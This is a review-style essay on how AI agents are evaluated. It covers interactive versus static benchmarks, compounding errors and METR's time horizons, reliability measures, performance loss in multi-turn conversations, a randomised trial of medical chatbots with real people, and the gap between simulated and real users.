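Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless something else constrains it. The claim is broad, but the evidence for it comes mostly from Atari games and one family of agents. They note that Agarwal and colleagues (2020) obtained strong results from a fixed dataset of 200 million steps, whereas their own passive agent learned from only the latest million. Increasing this to four million slowed the passive agent's decline but did not prevent it. The result applies less directly to behaviour cloning, which does not estimate the value of actions that the expert did not take.

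### Gathering information

An agent that can act can gather information by opening a drawer, asking a question or trying an arm of a bandit to learn how often it gives a reward. Static tests rarely require this, because whoever writes a question usually includes the facts needed to answer it.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 46 puzzles that leave out essential facts. Each is a short, strange story with a hidden explanation. The model has 20 turns to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an explanation, and a second model that knows the solution replies. All six models tested scored 0% without asking questions. With questions, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 30.4%, GPT-5 mini solved 17.4%, and the weakest, Qwen3-Max, solved 4.3%. The zeros mainly confirm that the puzzles work as intended, since the researchers chose stories that nobody could explain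 without further facts. The scores with questions are more informative, but 30.4% is only 14 puzzles, so the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 45%. The results are also limited to models from 2025.

In another of their tests, a model builds a web page from an incomplete description and may ask one yes-or-no question in each of 20 rounds. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 57.1, up from 53.2 with a single attempt, but Kimi K2 gained only 0.15 points from the same number of questions. Being able to ask questions helps little if a model asks unhelpful ones or makes poor use of the answers.

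### The same 120 tasks with and without interaction

The comparisons above change both the task and the format. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs an interactive test with a static version that uses the same scenes and goals. Its software simulates an assistant in smart glasses. The model under test receives the wearer's view of a room and can only speak. A second language model plays the wearer and turns the advice into actions, such as opening a fridge. The simulator carries out these actions and shows the new view. A task counts as passed only if every required object ends up in the right state. The simulated wearer passed every task with an ideal assistant and none without an assistant.

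For the static version, the researchers stopped each episode just before the assistant had to answer or decide, and asked one question about the images up to that point. The table gives the average scores of the eight models that took both versions, with 20 tasks in each group.

| Type of task | What the static question asks for | Static (%) | Interactive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a user step by step | The next instruction | 44 | 13 |
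| Planning under limits of time or equipment | The whole plan | 48 | 19 |
| Helping a blind user | The next instruction | 53 | 31 |
| Making an everyday decision | The answer or choice | 65 | 61 |
| Preventing a mistake | Whether to stop the user, and why | 68 | 28 |
| Finding an object | Where the object is | 47 | 26 |
| All tasks | | 54 | 30 |

The static scores are much higher, but the order of the models is similar. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in both versions, with 62% on the static one and 42% on the interactive one, and the rank correlation across the eight models is 0.78. This correlation is very uncertain with so few models, but the results give more support to the claim that static scores overstate performance than to the claim that they rank systems wrongly.

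Feedback alone does not account for the drop, because a static item contains a single question while most of the interactive tasks require many correct instructions in a row. A model that answered 90% of separate questions correctly would answer ten in a row correctly only 35% of the time, even if no answer affected a later question. Scores hardly fell on the decision tasks, which often depend on one judgement. A fairer comparison would give the model every question from a task in static form and require all the answers to be correct.

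In the prevention tasks, the static version also gives the model a hint that the interactive version doesn't. In one task, the user is about to put bread dough in the oven without first cutting an X in it. The static question is whether the assistant should interrupt, which suggests that something may be wrong. In the interactive version, the model has to detect the omission without a prompt and warn the user before the oven door closes.

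Wang and colleagues also looked for the first serious mistake in each failed interactive run. For every model, 70% to 86% of these mistakes were in perception or memory, such as misreading the scene or losing track of an object. When they gave three models a running list of notes, scores rose by 5 to 15 points on the prevention and finding tasks, but two of the models scored 5 points lower on planning.

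Interaction can also help a model. Without being instructed to, some models prompted the wearer to look around the room or turn a package over to show its label. A recorded video can't respond to such requests. This may be one reason Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85% of the decision tasks in the interactive version and only 70% in the static one, though with 20 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

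### ARC-AGI-3

Low scores on interactive tests can go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation later reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

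The foundation's report on GPT-6 Astra also gives a score of 99.9% from the same day, obtained with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games). The foundation uses the 62.7% from its standard harness to compare the model with others. According to the report, the other harness uses features that OpenAI, the model's developer, designed for managing context (the information from earlier steps that the model can still use). These features may help in a game without instructions, because a player that loses the results of its earlier experiments has to repeat them. As The Next Web points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), both scores are from the same date, so the gap between them is not progress over time.

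## Long tasks carried out by language-model agents

At each step, a language-model agent reads its instructions and the record of everything that has happened so far, writes a command or a message, and receives the result. A long task can take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one stays in the record that the model reads at every later step.

In its first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of human text from the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are always the ones a human wrote, even where the model would have written something else. When the model generates text, it continues from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It is policy-induced shift with tokens as the actions, and Foster and colleagues treat text generation as a kind of imitation learning. But their strongest guarantee for plain copying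 requires an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, and human writers don't do that.

### The argument from (1 − ε)^T

A popular argument against language-model agents, associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, doesn't need any distribution shift. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that all T steps go right is

(1 − ε)^T

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never. At 99.9% accuracy, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. LeCun made this argument about compounding errors in a 2023 talk, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model generates each token from the ones before it).

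Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue for optimism. Solving it for the number of steps H that an agent completes with probability s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε)

The task length H that an agent has a 50% chance of completing is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the score on a benchmark of single steps by only 0.09 percentage points, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. So a static score can also understate how much an agent has improved.

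Both readings assume that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors in time, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The result also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a token and every error is fatal, a model with 99% accuracy would almost never finish a page of a thousand tokens. Language models routinely write good pages, so either they err far less often or most wrong tokens do little harm.

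### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or knowledge. Each model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one of the words, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers first told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

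All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of answering every turn correctly through turn 15, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. The models were almost perfect at looking up and adding when each was tested separately, but made errors when they also had to keep track of the total.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on. Length alone could explain this, since models often do worse with more text to read, or the model's earlier mistakes could be causing new ones. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect when the record had no errors, so length did not explain their decline.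 Their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and making the model larger did not help. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

One suggested explanation for why a model's errors lead to more errors is that the model is trained to produce the most likely continuation, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. This resembles self-delusion, in which a model treats its own past answers as evidence about the world, except that here it treats them as evidence about what sort of answer comes next.

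Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the effect by ignoring their mistakes rather than by noticing and correcting them. Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their earlier totals in every turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking filled up their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, though it only suits tasks in which the older turns no longer matter.

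Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one go. In another test, the model received many words at once and had to give the correct total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. If errors were independent and any error made the total wrong, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4's about one in 2,000. Those two models would be almost impossible to tell apart on a test of single steps.

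It is less clear how much of this carries over to real agents. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and found that the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require web browsing and file handling), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that judging such cases is subjective, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do the step correctly. The models in the controlled experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The paper presents self-conditioning as an observation about those models, and further training might change this behavior.

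### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure for tasks closer to real work comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

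METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, and has experts estimate the rest. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula, which for a task of length *t* amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

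By this measure, progress has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The last of these is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. According to METR's announcement of the current version (2026), the suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or longer. None takes more than 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public research-engineering tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic, the model's developer, said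 it had not trained on them.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, but could establish only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. It also added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In early September, that model was still the latest entry in the chart's log.

The figures also apply only to the kind of work METR tests, which is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR reports similar time horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models misread what is on it.

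### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's curve shows how success falls with task length but not why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This is the (1 − ε)^T argument with minutes as steps. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human one day would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

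The model makes a prediction that anyone can check against METR's figures:

80% time horizon / 50% time horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered the ratio, 0.25, close enough to what a constant failure rate predicts, given the noise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half.

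Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce such a gap even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Ord notes this effect in a footnote, and an invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the 40% of tasks that are hard and 20 hours on the 60% that are easy. On 28-minute tasks, it fails nearly half of the hard ones and almost none of the easy ones, so its overall success rate is 80%. On tasks of a few hours, it fails nearly all the hard ones, but the easy ones keep its overall success rate above 50% up to a length of about 5 hours 17 minutes. The 80% time horizon is therefore 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The example's numbers were chosen to resemble those of Claude Opus 4.5, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

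METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around the model's time horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures occurred independently and at the same rate in every task, all six runs would succeed on only about 1.6% of tasks of that length. So failures depend heavily on the task, and the assumption of independent errors with one common rate is wrong.

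The way METR measures time horizons may also account for part of the gap. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's formula can fit these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the 80% time horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% one nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect, and METR estimates that one in five of the experts' guesses at these lengths is off by more than a factor of four.

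#### A failure rate that declines

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change over the course of a task:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long a task can be before failure becomes likely. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, which gives Ord's curve. If *k* is below 1, the rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. He puts *k* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

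A *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 has a ratio of 0.09, which implies a *k* of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of *k* for that model was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspects noise.

Hamilton interprets the declining failure rate as a sign that agents improve during a task by overcoming problems. The data can't show this directly, because METR records whether an attempt succeeded but not when it went wrong. The curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and Hamilton himself stresses that their length and difficulty are hard to separate. In the invented example above, the overall failure rate declines although no agent improves, because attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail first. Interpreting the lower *k* for humans has the same weakness, since the human data mix people of different abilities.

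The data don't clearly favour either formula. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven. The two curves are close at middling success rates but far apart at high ones. According to Ord, the tasks on which an agent succeeds 99% of the time are one-twentieth as long by Hamilton's curve as by METR's. A 99% time horizon therefore can't be worked out from a 50% one by formula.

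### Succeeding every time

An agent with an average success rate of 50% may succeed on the same half of its tasks every time, or it may have a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task. In the first case, a user can learn which tasks to give the agent. Two measures distinguish these cases. For *k* attempts at the same task (unrelated to Hamilton's *k*), pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all succeed.

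If an agent has even odds of success on every attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts (pass@6) is 98%, and its chance of succeeding all six times (pass^6) is 1.6%. If it always succeeds on the same half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, both figures are 50%. GPT-5 falls in between, with its tasks split into thirds that it always, sometimes or never solves. If it has even odds on each task it sometimes solves, pass@6 is about 66% and pass^6 about 34%. Pass@k is useful to developers who can check the results and keep the best, while pass^k matters to an airline whose agent handles the same refund request from thousands of customers.

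In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such differences for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, using GAIA and τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

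Success rates rose a good deal over those two years. The researchers' overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Every model often failed tasks it could solve, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Most agents coped well when the researchers made a fifth of the tool calls fail, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered many agents' success rates.

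The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over the five runs, so it is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Rabanser and colleagues designed it to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90% therefore keeps a consistency of 0.64, although its pass^5 rises from practically zero to 59%. An agent can thus become far more useful while its score stays flat, but a flat score does mean that better average performance has not removed the element of chance from single runs. The overall score also rewards an agent for taking the same path and using the same amount of resources each time, which many users won't care about. The results may not hold for other agents, because the study used only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each.

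### What longer time horizons do to premise 4

Premise 4 of the argument against static scores was that errors accumulate because neither the agent nor its surroundings correct them quickly enough. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon grew about 180-fold, so a prediction in 2023 that errors would limit language-model agents to tasks of a few minutes would have been wrong, at least for software.

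*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The growth alone doesn't show that agents correct their mistakes, since a 180-fold lower error rate would produce it without any correction. But the paper's explanation makes sense for software, where a program that crashes usually produces an error message, and the agent can change the code and run it again. An agent that misreads a screen may get no such message.

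Whether premise 4 holds now depends on how long the task is and how much reliability it requires. Claude Opus 4.6 completes half of the 12-hour tasks in METR's suite, but it reaches 80% only on tasks about an hour long. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its internal work to argue that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

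A person can also correct an agent's mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant if somebody reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

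## Interaction with people

People who ask for help bring difficulties that benchmark questions don't. They may leave out an essential fact, misunderstand the reply, lose patience, or understand the advice and ignore it. An incomplete request gives the model less information to work with, but people may ignore even a perfect answer.

In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to estimate how often real users are difficult. The model sorted 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots, and put 22.6% of them into one of six difficult categories. Incomplete requests were the most common, followed by requests with too much information and those with made-up details. Changes of goal, impatience and hostility appeared mainly in the later turns of long conversations, which single-question tests don't cover. These shares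 are rough, since a language model did the sorting and gave each conversation only one label.

### One request spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how incomplete requests affect language models' performance. They took 600 instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks, covering six tasks: writing Python code, querying a database, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, describing a table and summarising documents. They used a language model to split each instruction into pieces, then checked and corrected the result. The first piece states the goal and each later piece adds one detail. In one maths problem, a boy makes snowballs at one rate while they melt at another, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until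 the boy is ready for his snowball fight. The two rates and the target of 60 follow in separate messages.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has all the pieces of the problem, reveals at most one per message, and rephrases each to fit the conversation. The model being tested is not told that more information is coming. Whenever it proposes a complete answer, a program scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The model can therefore attempt the same problem several times, which should make the split version easier.

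Models did much worse in conversation than when they received the complete instruction. In their introduction, Laban and colleagues report an average drop of 25 points, from 90% to 65%, but their results table shows a larger drop. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the 15 models averaged about 84% with the complete instruction and 49% in conversation. Across all six tasks, they lost an average of 39% of their original score. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as large a share as small ones, and so did the two reasoning models.

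In a control, a model that received all the pieces at once as a list kept 95% of its original score on average, so the rewording was not the main cause. The number of pieces also mattered little. In a test of 31 instructions split into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both did markedly worse with as few as two.

#### Lost ability and lost consistency

A lower average can mean that a model no longer manages a task at all or that it manages it less often. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues ran ten conversations per instruction and computed two numbers from the ten scores:

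aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is a model's score when a conversation goes well, and unreliability is the gap between its scores in good and bad conversations. Compared with giving the model the complete instruction, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The researchers conclude that the models became much less consistent but only slightly less able.

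That conclusion depends heavily on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. On a task with right-or-wrong answers, under the usual way of computing percentiles, an instruction has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 whether the model solves it in two of ten conversations or in eight. A model that used to solve an instruction every time and now solves it half the time has lost no aptitude by this measure. The result does establish that a good outcome usually remained possible, but a user normally has only one conversation in which to get it.

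Making the model less random did little to make it consistent in split conversations. Developers control randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 with complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in split conversations. About 30 points remained even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models are not fully deterministic at zero, and in a conversation a small difference in an early reply can change every message after it.

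According to Laban and colleagues, the models tended to answer too soon and guess the missing details. They then built on those answers when the real details arrived, and they gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. Building on early guesses resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which errors in the record lead to more errors.

The best evidence for this comes from a variant in which the user finishes by restating every piece in one message. GPT-4o solved 76.6% of the tasks scored as right or wrong in this variant, compared with 90.9% when it received the same pieces as a list in a fresh conversation. The final message contained all the necessary information in both cases, so the earlier turns lowered the score by about 14 points.

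### The objection that users and models misunderstand each other

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this account. They divide the model's task in two, working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might intend. The models do well with complete instructions, so in this view they can still carry out the task, and the error comes from the second factor. When a message is ambiguous, the model assumes what an average user would mean. Answering early is then a reasonable strategy, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies.

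The simulated user makes the problem worse because it often does not object when the model guesses wrongly. It just supplies the next detail, which the model treats as agreement. A person who asked for a function that sorts names and got one that sorts dates would probably point out the mistake. Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because the user has left out information that the model needs.

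They repeated the test on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, putting the pieces in a logical order. They also added a "mediator", a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows guidelines that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions, using five examples from each task.

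| Model | Complete instruction (%) | Split (%) | Split, with mediator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper reports 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1%. The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the loss for each model. Two simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini far less. Its score rose from 53.6% to 54.7% with a summary of the conversation and to 56.5% with a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier messages, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem.

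These results show that a misreading can be repaired, but they fit the original explanation just as well. Under one guideline, the mediator must collect details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies, which removes the early wrong answers that Laban and colleagues blame. The mediator also sees only messages that the assistant has, so the necessary information must have been in the conversation. The benchmark ensures this by revealing every piece unless the model succeeds sooner.

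The point about passive users is untested, because Liu and colleagues did not try a simulator that objects to wrong guesses. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because their simulated user stays on topic and always supplies all the information eventually, which real users often fail to do. Both groups may be right about the part of the simulator they discuss, but these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

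The claim about training looks too strong. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training closed most of the gap in five models, using only each model's own behaviour on complete instructions as a guide to correct answers. Part of the training taught the models to wait to answer until they had enough information. The evaluation used the test instructions from Laban and colleagues, about 100 per task, and two further tasks, so it is less clear how the trained models would do with people.

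### Newer models

Laban's team has since retested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures seem to use different baselines. The 39% compares conversations that split the instruction into pieces with the original instruction, while the 33% seems to compare them with a list of those pieces. Measured against the list, the older models lost about 36%.

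The loss also depends on the task. Handa and Azad (*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, 2026) split 750 questions that require several linked facts and let the assistant search a collection of documents before each reply. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with seven search methods. The average loss was 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages and 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%. Their scoring is lenient because it counts the best answer given at any point in a conversation.

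Some of the loss occurred before any conversation, because certain search methods did worse when a single message gave the question as a list of informal clues. With other methods, the search found the right documents over several turns, but the model failed to combine them. HippoRAG2 scored highest on complete questions and still came first despite losing the most points, falling from 50.6 to 43.8 out of 100. The rank correlation between the two formats is 0.79, based on the average scores of all seven methods. Testing on complete questions would have overstated how well each method works, but it would still have identified the best one.

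Results on real follow-up questions are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on later ones, but the later questions have different content and may simply be more difficult.

### A randomised trial with medical scenarios

In all the experiments above except *ThReadMed-QA*, a program supplied the user's messages. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with people. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups had chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

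Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the correct level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group gave 600 responses.

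The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. But when people used those models, at most 34.5% of responses in each of the three groups named a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% gave the right level of care.

The control group did better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' responses named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient's immediate safety.

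#### Where the information got lost

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The table compares how often each model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario and when talking to a participant.

| Model | With the full scenario (%) | In conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

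Averaged over the models, about 26 percentage points were lost because the model did not mention a relevant condition during the conversation. At least another 34 points were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had mentioned it. Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so their selection was only slightly better than the models' full list.

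Bean and colleagues then read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. One deliberately withheld a detail to check the model's answer against it.

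The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them when their accounts are incomplete. A test of a model's medical knowledge may not require it to interview anyone.

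Exam questions did not reveal the problem. The researchers picked 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same medical conditions as the scenarios. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may be more careful or more frightened. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. The results for newer models in split conversations suggest some progress in handling incomplete requests, but they don't apply to the second loss, which occurred after the model had mentioned the right condition.

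### Simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to use user simulators instead. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both higher than the rates for the real participants.

The simulated patients were also far more uniform than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose wrongly. If choosing the level of care in a scenario was easy for simulated patients, it was only slightly more likely to be easy for people, and for naming conditions there was no relation. A developer who used the simulated patients to find the scenarios in which people need the most help would have picked the wrong ones.

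### τ-bench with 451 people

The same question arises for agents that carry out a user's request. τ-bench, the customer-service simulation that Rabanser and colleagues used, covers an airline and an online shop. Each task gives a simulated customer a goal and some constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has company rules to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The customer and the agent exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program compares the resulting database with the expected result and records a success or a failure.

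Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the tasks, the agent and the scoring the same. They hired 451 participants in the United States, who played the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as simulated customers.

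The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable of the 31 simulators. A typical simulator inflates the score by less than this 14-point gap. The agent's success rates were below 63.6% with four models specially trained to imitate users or write like humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role descriptions, since their behaviour was not especially human.

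#### How simulated customers behave

Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customers' messages and measured how far each simulator resembled people. If M is the simulator's rate for a feature and H is the rate for people,

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 if the rates are equal. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, a similarity of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, against 29.0% of people's, a similarity of 7.

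The simulators tended to be wordy and polite, and often gave names, order numbers and other details before the agent asked for them, while people gave information in fragments. Simulators made fewer accusations than people did when something went wrong. GPT-4o proposed another way forward in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for the agent.

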